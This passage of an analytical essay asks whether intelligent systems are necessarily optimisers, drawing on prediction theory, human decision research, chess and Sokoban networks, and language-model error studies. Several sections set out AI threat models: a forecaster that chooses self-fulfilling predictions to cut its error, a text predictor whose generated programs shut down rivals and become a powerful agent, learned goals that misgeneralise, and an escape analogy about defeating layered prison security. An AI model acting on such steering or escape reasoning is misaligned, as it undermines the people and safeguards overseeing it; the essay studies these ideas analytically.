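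Drexler accepts much of this. He expects the whole system to tend towards preserving itself, improving its technology and acquiring resources, because people keep useful software and competition rewards improvements. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to those of an economy, which has no will of its own. He also warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. His collection of services therefore illustrates well how a system can be intelligent without being a single agent, but it is a poor example of intelligence without optimisation.

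His expectation that abilities would stay in separate systems also looks wrong now. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a single language model can now translate a letter, suggest a route and write a program. Developers first train these models to predict text, so the debate about predictors now matters more in practice.

### Reducing error and changing events

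A predictor that learns reduces its own error, so it may be optimising for low error. A system can reduce error by fitting its forecasts to events or by changing events to fit its forecasts. The best possible forecaster of a fair coin has an error of 1 bit per toss, which would fall to zero if it could replace the coin with a two-headed one. A system that steered the world towards low error would replace the coin, but Solomonoff's formula for prediction doesn't compare the consequences of different forecasts.

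A neural network's training procedure searches for ways to reduce error, but this doesn't make the finished network an optimiser, any more than good design makes a bottle cap an optimiser.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because people react to it. *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* excludes this possibility by definition: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." But suppose a bank's customers read a daily forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is low, they leave their money in and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is high, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once published, but the average error would be 0.29 bits for the first and only 0.08 bits for the second, because the result is more certain. A system that chose its forecast to minimise error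 would therefore announce 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

A forecaster that published 99% by mistake would do the same damage without steering towards anything, just as a false rumour might. How developers score forecasts therefore matters a great deal. If they score them against records of past events, the forecasts can't affect those events. If they publish forecasts, wait for the public to react and keep the most accurate systems, they may unintentionally select systems that make events more predictable.

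Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't hold here either. If a crowd always did the opposite of what the predictor rated more likely, the predictor would be wrong every time. The guarantee covers only computable processes, and this crowd's behaviour would depend on a predictor that isn't computable.

### Getting a plan from a predictor

A predictor might also produce a plan for somebody else to carry out. Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a very capable text predictor that has no wants, no memory between uses and only enough computation per use for about ten seconds of human thought. When the user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the predictor suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program.

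The program written by the predictor queries it for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The code might crash, or it might place a lot of orders. In the worst case, some of the new programs coordinate better, shut down less organised programs and become a powerful agent. The predictor hasn't changed. It wrote the first program because that was a good answer, and the optimisation takes place in the programs around it.

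In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, which makes dangerous plans available, and that agents are only the means of carrying out those plans. A commenter objects that this treats agency as independent of optimisation power, and argues that the two are not independent on any reasonable definition.

The story shows that someone can turn a predictor into part of an agent with very little extra code. Changing "paperclips" to "staples" would also give the agent a new goal. But a person, not the predictor, starts the process by running the program. Accurate prediction also does not always produce an excellent plan. If the predictor is continuing a conversation between ordinary people, the most likely answer is an ordinary one. The prompt in the story instead describes a smart and helpful language model,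 so the predictor has to predict what such a system would write.

### One predictor, many characters

In 2022 a writer known as janus argued that language models in general are best thought of as simulators. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, contrasts this view with three older categories of AI. In Alexander's examples, an agent sets about stopping global warming without further instructions, a genie writes and sends an angry letter when told to, and an oracle answers a question about climate policy. According to janus, a model trained only to predict text is none of these, but it can produce all of them as characters.

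Suppose a model is writing a story in which a thief hides some jewels and a detective looks for them. The model has to predict sensible plans for both, so we can't attribute either character's goal to it. Similarly, a person obeys the laws of physics, but we don't attribute the person's aims to those laws. A better predictor can portray a more competent detective, but it can also portray an incompetent one more accurately.

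This argument about what training for prediction rewards gives a good reason not to assume that a predictor has one fixed goal, but it doesn't show that the predictor works by imitating whatever produced the text. If a page contains 8,051 followed by its factors, 83 and 97, the author may have started with the factors and multiplied them. The predictor is given the product first and has to find the factors, which is harder. Predicting text can therefore require more skill than writing it, and a trained network might learn to search internally to do it.

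Developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if people or automatic tests score them highly. Alexander argues that the result is still a simulator, but one fixed in the role of a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a current version of this view. It proposes that models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, it notes that assistants often appear to express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

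The account probably still explains where much of an assistant's character comes from, but it is a weaker reason to think that the model has no goals of its own. When a model learns from existing text, its output can't change the text it has to match. Reinforcement scores what the model produces, and sometimes what its actions lead to, so it can reward steering, just as scoring a forecast after the bank's customers have reacted to it can. Reinforcement also makes attributing goals to the model more useful for predicting its behaviour. We can't say what a pure text predictor will "try" to do until we see the prompt, but if later training has fixed one character, we can expect the model to try to help across many different prompts.

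### Must a broadly intelligent system act?

If "broadly intelligent" means competent at many kinds of task, a system that never acts can qualify, just as an engineer can be competent even if the client makes the repairs. An examiner could show Solomonoff's predictor a long record of faults and correct diagnoses, add a new fault and read off the most likely diagnosis. The same method would work for translating letters or planning routes.

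The predictor would still fail some tests, such as a driving test, unless something connected its predictions of what a good driver would do to the steering wheel. The only reply to the LessWrong question was that agents are probably more effective at doing things. That is a good reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't make prediction without action unintelligent. The claim that every broadly intelligent system steers the world is therefore false in principle.

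The claim that every intelligent system searches internally is harder to test with Solomonoff's predictor, which avoids choosing between hypotheses only by averaging over infinitely many programs. A real predictor has limited time, so it cannot do this. To find the factors of 8,051, it must either search for them or have learned something that makes the search unnecessary.

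## Human beings

People can translate letters, diagnose faults and plan routes, so they are the clearest example of a broadly intelligent system. They also learn and search with limited time, as any real predictor must. If people turn out not to be optimisers, the claim that intelligent systems must be optimisers is false, even if it holds for ideal agents.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way no utility function for money can explain. Imagine an urn of 100 numbered balls. Someone draws one ball, and the prize depends on its number. (Allais used francs, but later researchers usually use dollars.)

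| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A because it guarantees $1 million. They then choose D because its 10% chance of $5 million looks better than C's 11% chance of $1 million.

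This violates independence, the axiom that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 balls, A matches C and B matches D, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. To check this, let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of u. Preferring A to B requires u > 0.89u + 0.1, so 0.11u > 0.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.1 > 0.11u, so no value of u allows both preferences.

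In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested 955 students in Nairobi. Of those who only imagined winning large sums, 46% violated independence, mostly by choosing A and D. Other students played for real money and made only one of the two choices. If everyone obeyed independence, the share choosing A over B would match the share choosing C over D, apart from chance variation. The shares were 14.8% and 5.1% with small prizes, and 56.0% and 31.8% with prizes 100 times larger, the biggest of which was worth several months' income. Higher stakes therefore made the violation more common. Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because random errors push both shares towards 50%, which would narrow the gap.

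Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and it can reverse if the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst prizes. In one laboratory experiment they cite, which used small prizes, only 5% to 8% of participants violated independence. The Nairobi results suggest that large real prizes also produce the effect, which matters because people's most important decisions have high stakes.

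These choices are not necessarily mistakes. According to Mongin (2017), Allais offered them as an argument about what is rational, and decision theorists generally treated them as evidence about behaviour only from the late 1970s. Someone might reasonably dread getting nothing after refusing a certain million. Suppose this disappointment has a utility of −0.2 and a million has a utility of 0.9. A is then worth 0.9 and B 0.899, while C is worth 0.099 and D 0.1, so choosing A and D maximises expected utility. Schwarz describes this kind of defence of expected utility theory. Its drawback is that the more finely we divide outcomes, the less a utility function predicts.

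Regret may not be the main cause either. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates*, by Seak, Jain and colleagues, reports violations in both people and monkeys when the two species faced matching payoffs. It suggests the most likely reason is that both species weight probabilities subjectively.

### Stopping at good enough

Maximising expected utility also takes a lot of calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people do, or even can do, these calculations in complicated situations. People often take the first option they find that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

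One of Simon's examples is someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. If buyers offer $13,500, then $14,200, then $16,000, the seller accepts the third offer and never learns that the next buyer would have paid $25,000. Taking the first acceptable offer doesn't require a list of all the offers or any probabilities.

It can be hard to tell a satisficer from an optimiser who counts the cost of looking. Suppose that every price from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely and that waiting for another offer costs the seller $1,250. A seller who already has an offer of t dollars can expect one more offer to improve on it by an average of

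(20,000 − t)² / 20,000

At t = 15,000 this is exactly $1,250, so $15,000 is the best threshold. A seller who calculated this threshold would behave the same way as one who just felt that $15,000 was fair.

Market behaviour is also weak evidence that people are optimisers. People generally buy less of something when its price rises, as utility maximisers would. But Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), cites Gary Becker's argument that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, would produce the same pattern, because a higher price changes what people can afford.

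Satisficing is good evidence that people don't always maximise, but much weaker evidence that they don't optimise. If one option in 1,024 is good enough, someone who keeps looking until they find one scores at least 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, with a random pick as the default. Satisficing can also involve internal search. Simon represents "good enough" as a score of 1 and everything else as 0, and describes chess players who examine moves until they find one that leads to a clearly won position. These players generate candidates and score them, and differ from a maximiser mainly in when they stop.

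### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that people are not optimisers of reproductive success, even though evolution selected them for it. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Natural selection built mechanisms that worked in ancestral conditions, and those mechanisms now produce behaviour whether or not it still helps anyone reproduce. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it would have helped them when salt was harder to get, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

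Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of ice cream, which has more sugar and fat than any ancestral food. People are drawn to it because their taste buds evolved to direct them towards sugar and fat when both were scarce. A person who deliberately maximised the spread of their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies when they are not starving, so calling them fitness-maximisers fails the test of prediction.

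This doesn't show that people have no targets. A chess computer only executes instructions, yet it steers towards checkmate. Its instructions continue to serve checkmate in positions that nobody foresaw, while a taste for sugar stops serving reproduction once sugar is cheap. But someone who wants chocolate is still steering towards a target, which is chocolate rather than descendants. They can find out which shops are open, walk to another if the nearest has run out, and borrow money for the bus. Tooby and Cosmides allow for this, since they think some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

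### Looking for the objective in the brain

Hubinger and colleagues define optimisers by their internal search, and use "mesa-optimiser" for an optimiser produced by another optimiser. People are supposed to be the standard example, because evolution produced them. Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people don't fit the definition, because most of what they do, such as walking around or talking to others, involves no explicit optimisation. The definition also requires an explicit objective, and nobody knows of a part of the brain that holds one. Barnett expects that even a coherent objective would be very difficult to extract.

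Barnett concludes that the definition is too narrow. If people can be dangerous without meeting the definition, so can AI systems. For example, developers might train a network in a maze where going to the nearest key usually earns a reward. The network could do well by following a wall until it sees a key and then moving towards it. In a new maze where keys are worthless, the network would still collect them competently, although it never searches among plans. Someone who inspected it for a stored objective might find none and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

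One of the people who wrote the definition replied that they were happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the standard by which some process selected it. The second claim is true of people however their brains work.

Others defended the definition by pointing to people who clearly plan, such as terrorists preparing an attack or someone trying to get out of debt. Barnett accepts that a person who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet, adds the costs and picks the cheapest would count as an optimiser, but regards this as unusual. In Barnett's view, the brain normally considers at most three or four alternatives for each action and relies mostly on habits and rules of thumb.

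Simon's chess experiment suggests how far a person's options may be narrowed before the person searches them. He estimated that the next 16 moves of a middle game, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could examine fewer than 100. If the good lines of play are among them, cutting 10²⁴ to 100 amounts to about 73 bits of selection, while choosing the best of 100 amounts to less than 7. People do search, but mostly among options that something else has already selected.

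Even a small amount of search can matter a lot. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never plans to escape but would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol will get past all five only once in 100,000 chances. Bob, like Alice, will look for a plan that defeats all five at once, so the prison's architect should treat him like Alice even though he is psychologically more like Carol.

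This seems to be the right way to apply the definition to people. The definition fits particular episodes of thought, such as Bob's hour of planning, much better than it fits a whole person.

### Roads and helicopters

The best evidence that people are optimisers is that they build things, such as roads and helicopters, that would be extremely unlikely to exist if nobody wanted them. Suppose a government announces that it will connect two towns by road within five years. The probability that wind and rain alone would produce 40 kilometres of level asphalt between them is too small to estimate. If a landslide buries part of the route, the engineers clear it or go round, and if a contractor goes bankrupt, the government hires another. The government named the target in advance, so nobody can object that an observer chose it to fit the result. Knowing the target also lets us predict where the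 asphalt will be in five years, although we can't predict where any particular worker will be on a given day.

People, like thermostats, can steer toward a target without a stable utility function. Engineers building a road need to know what counts as finished, but they don't need to rank every gamble over possible roads. Their target has to last only as long as the project. It doesn't have to stay in anyone's head, because the drawings and contracts remain if an engineer loses interest.

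Inconsistent choices can also do little harm. Suppose someone in the Allais experiment chooses A and D, and values $1 million at 0.8 on a scale where nothing is 0 and $5 million is 1. A is then worth 0.8 to them and B is worth 0.812, so by choosing A they lose about 1% of the difference in value between nothing and $5 million. D is the correct choice given the same values, so this small loss is all they suffer from violating independence. An engineer who miscalculates the strength of a bridge, by contrast, may lose the whole bridge.

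Over longer periods, changing preferences matter more. A city might spend ten years building tramlines, tear them up and later rebuild them. Each project hits a small target, but the whole sequence need not serve any lasting aim. This supports Dmytry's remark that the ancient Egyptians could not have said what humanity was working towards.

### Goals as detailed pictures

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Ngo proposes another alternative to describing people as having utility functions. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how someone wants the world to be. The idea comes from predictive processing, which treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what a person will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what they will do. Ngo considers the proposal unfinished, partly because it is unclear what a model of the world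 is.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, typically based on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect with a goal-model of a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how far a building falls short of it, or whether a 60% chance of one cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another. The architect can still keep moving towards the ideal, as a guided missile corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left.

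This explains well how someone can steer skilfully and still have gaps in their preferences. But a picture of the finished cathedral isn't always enough. If the money runs out and the architect must give up either the spire or the side chapels, they have to compare two imperfect buildings, and they may not be able to tell from the picture which is better. They need at least a rough ranking of the options they face.

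Steering towards a picture also works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company growing by making corrections, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive has to choose between plans first. This suggests that people use selection to choose a goal or plan and control to carry it out. Ngo suggests that the criteria for choosing come from another control process. People think of themselves as good, successful or loved, and they choose goals and plans that maintain this identity.

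People can also maintain an identity by ignoring evidence against it, as Ngo notes, much as a candle near the sensor can make a thermostat register a cold room as warm. Someone who avoids looking at their company's accounts can go on feeling successful while the company fails. So even if people control their identities very well, they may not steer the world well.

A commenter objected that choosing a career is still control in the sense of *Selection vs Control*, because the student will have only one career and must predict their own abilities in advance. A dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the coach's favourite would be much closer to selection. The objection is right that the student will have only one career, but the student can compare several plans in their head before starting, and that comparison is internal search whether we call the choice selection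 or control.

Another reader asked where identities come from and why people prefer some to others. One reply was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this ultimately depends on what their brain chemistry has rewarded, although an established identity can survive even torture. If this is right, control of identity can't be the whole explanation. Before a child has any identity to maintain, rewards must already be strengthening some patterns of behaviour more than others, which is closer to selection than to control.

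## Chess programs with and without search

Chess is a good test of the internal-search definition because programs can choose moves in two ways. Some look ahead through possible continuations. Others put the position through a trained neural network that has no look-ahead routine. If both kinds play well, a system can be very good at a difficult task without a programmed search, though it may have learned to search during training.

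### Searching a game tree

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. A program scores the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White.

| White's move | One reply | Other reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Move A could gain the most, but Black will choose the reply that leaves White three pawns down. The program therefore scores each move by the result of Black's best reply, a method called minimax, and plays B. Once it has found that B guarantees at least +1, it can drop C as soon as it finds the reply that scores 0, because Black's other reply can't make C any better for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, matters because a chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so two moves by each side can be played in about 30⁴, or 810,000,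 ways.

According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Deep Blue and Stockfish use this kind of search. AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search instead. Their neural networks pick out promising moves and estimate who will win, and the search concentrates on the lines that look best.

All these programs meet the internal-search definition, because they generate candidate moves and score them by a stored rule. The rule is also easy to change. If the players switch to a variant in which each side tries to lose, a programmer can reverse the sign of all six scores, and the same search will now choose C, which guarantees a score of at least 0.

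### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict the results of Stockfish's search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This took about 8,864 days of computing and produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which the networks learned to predict.

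To play, the program by Ruoss and colleagues runs its network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies, but it generates and scores candidate moves, so it arguably meets the internal-search definition at a depth of one move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move in a single pass. Among small networks, this version solved 65.7% of test puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that scores every move. Most of the difference seems to arise because the single-pass version had far less training data.

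The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, its teacher, reached 2713 at 50 milliseconds per move. That gap implies an expected score of about 8% for the network against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

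The network's only input was the current position, so it couldn't detect when a game was about to be drawn by repetition. It could also fail to finish a won game. The training data rated every forced win at 100%, so the network did not learn to prefer a win in three moves to a win in five, and it could drift from one plan to another. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish when the top five moves all looked certain to win. A search program that scored all forced wins equally could drift too, so the lack of search does not fully explain the problem.

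*CHSM8* (2026) revises these ratings, putting the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 in games against Stockfish, below the 136-million-parameter version at 2584. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design that fits the geometry of the board. The design added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in major tournaments, though it used search in those games.

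Search still greatly improves play. A network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 1,658 when it plays its first choice without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. Solving puzzles and winning games are different skills, and one training method in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) raised a searchless network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point without making it a stronger player.

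### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren, in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, gives names to the two approaches. A direct optimiser works out a good answer when it meets a problem, as a tree search does. An amortised optimiser uses a function learned beforehand from examples of problems and good answers. For a chess position x, the two choose as follows:

direct: the move a with the highest score(x, a), worked out afresh

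amortised: the move f(x), where training chose f so that its answers to many example positions were as close as possible to known good ones

Training a model takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the computation used in training is amortised, or spread over many uses. *CHSM8* reports figures for ChessLFM, a model that can play with or without search. Without search, it takes 24 milliseconds per move and has a rating of 1687, compared with 759 milliseconds and a rating of 2001 with search.

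However, a learned function is hard to adapt to a new goal. Suppose a network has learned the worst-case scores in the table above, −3 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C. The players switch to the variant in which both sides try to lose, and a programmer tells the program to play the move with the lowest score. It will play A, which is the worst choice because Black now wants to lose too and will choose the reply that leaves White six pawns ahead. The learned scores are correct only if both players are trying to win, and the program can't recover the six original scores from them. Someone would have to relabel the training positions and retrain the network.

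Even a change that keeps the goal can make a searchless network play worse. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2054 to 1539 in this variant. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a searchless network still made legal moves in very unfamiliar positions. But it only partly adapted its strategy to Fischer random chess and to Horde, where one side has an army of pawns and the other wins by capturing them all. Programs with explicit search adapted better.

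Many systems combine the two approaches. Leela's network learns to predict which moves a search would select, and the search then uses the network to choose which moves to examine. According to Beren, people also combine them, acting almost automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and difficult.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network trained to give quick answers might have learned to search internally. Beren thinks powerful search is unlikely in a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, because search usually needs repetition and branching. Commenters replied that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimiser needs.

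Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network with the external search switched off. The network has 15 layers and stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

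They made a small change to each puzzle that altered the best move, ran the network on both boards, and copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the layer 10 numbers for the square where White's second move would end, h4 in the example, reduced the odds of the correct first move as much, on average, as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square typically had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

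They also found a link, one of about 1.5 million between squares, that carries information from the destination of White's second move back to the destination of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting this link had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier predicted White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained copy of the network.

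This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but the puzzles were unusually hard and each had a single best line. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of White's third and fourth moves. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it considers both.

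However, Cruz found no significant direct effect from the squares Black would move to, unless White was using the same squares. Minimax depends on the opponent's replies, so this counts against describing the network as a small game-tree search. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the replies in these puzzles are often obvious, and classifiers could detect some information about the replies.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network with a different method and again found look-ahead. They identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, only 7% of the features in either set were in both, so the network seems to assess different moves largely in parallel.

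The network's assessments could still be strange. In one position White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which had nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. A program that searched even one move ahead would have found the mate with or without the pawn.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such mistakes can occur even when look-ahead works. For each layer, they worked out which move Jenner and colleagues' network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found much the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

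The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same adjustment raised its success rate on an ordinary set of puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, though it also caused some new mistakes.

Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the right move and after the move the network had chosen, it rated the right move higher in 97% of the puzzles. The network could therefore score these moves correctly, but it didn't choose between them by that score. Both lookahead and learned preferences influence its choice, and the preferences sometimes override the lookahead. The network differs considerably from a system that searches for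 the option that scores highest on a stored objective.

### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence of learned search is better in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level impossible. Researchers trained these networks by rewarding success, without giving them a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The networks' design does help, though, because they run their layers three times before each move and carry information from one move to the next.

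Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal numbers, which squares the player would enter and which way it would push each box. These predictions formed routes across the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route.

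To check that the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its internal numbers so that they represented the long route as the plan, and counted how often the network solved the level by that route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer altered | Player takes long route | Random change | Box takes long route | Random change |
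|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving. During training, the ability to solve extra levels by waiting appeared at about the same time as the plans.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box or the player will leave each square. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased.

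The network extends routes square by square. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They did this by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

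They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, an optimiser produced by another optimiser. The case is much stronger than for Leela, because the network generates alternative routes, rejects bad ones and selects among the rest. But it's less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. Training penalised every step, yet the signals in the path channels don't measure the length of a route. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. A strict reader could object that it searches without scoring routes by a stored objective, though the same objection applies to gradient descent.

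### Where the optimising happens

Some people would say that a trained network doesn't optimise anything. Beren writes of amortised agents that "all the optimization occurred during training". For Ruoss and colleagues' network, some of the optimisation occurred before training, when Stockfish searched the positions that became training data. On this view, the finished network resembles the program that prints a stored value of √2.

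This is right about where the skill came from. But the program for √2 gives the same answer every time, whereas a chess network has to handle positions that nobody has labelled. It must compute something new for each one, and we can't tell from its training history whether that computation is a search. Evolution produced the human brain, and people still search when they plan an escape from prison. Similarly, training produced the Sokoban network's method for building routes, but the network builds the route for a new level itself. Beren allows that training might produce a direct optimiser inside an amortised one.

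Watching a system play often can't show whether it is searching. If a tree search and a single-pass network both find the best of 32 moves, each scores 5 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, with a random move as the default. Extra thinking time is a more useful test, because it helps a search but not a function that gives its answer in one pass. Researchers noticed as early as 2019 that extra time helped Sokoban networks, but Bush and colleagues thought complicated rules of thumb might explain this, so they examined the internal workings. Mistakes are ambiguous too. If Leela's network misses a mate in two, it may not have looked ahead, or it may have found the winning move and then discarded it.

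## Large language models

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Language models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Even a capable model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. How it fails across repeated attempts may help to show whether it is an optimiser. Its errors should be the same each time if it is skilfully pursuing the wrong target, but should vary widely if it has no stable target.

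### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this idea into a measurement. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in four attempts a model answers 10, 10, 10 and 14. The average answer is 11, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is 3, and the average squared error is 4. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error:

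error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance) = 3/4 = 0.75

A model that makes exactly the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and said how they would respond to situations such as being disconnected. For the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each repaired program passed. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

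On every kind of task, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4, perhaps because the model had more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes.

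Averaging several answers also helps, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. In the example above, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 3 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

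Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with model size, although the trend was noisy.

### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser directly. They wrote a program much like the one that finds the square root of two, but it moves downhill on a function of four variables in steps of fixed length. They recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each, then trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position.

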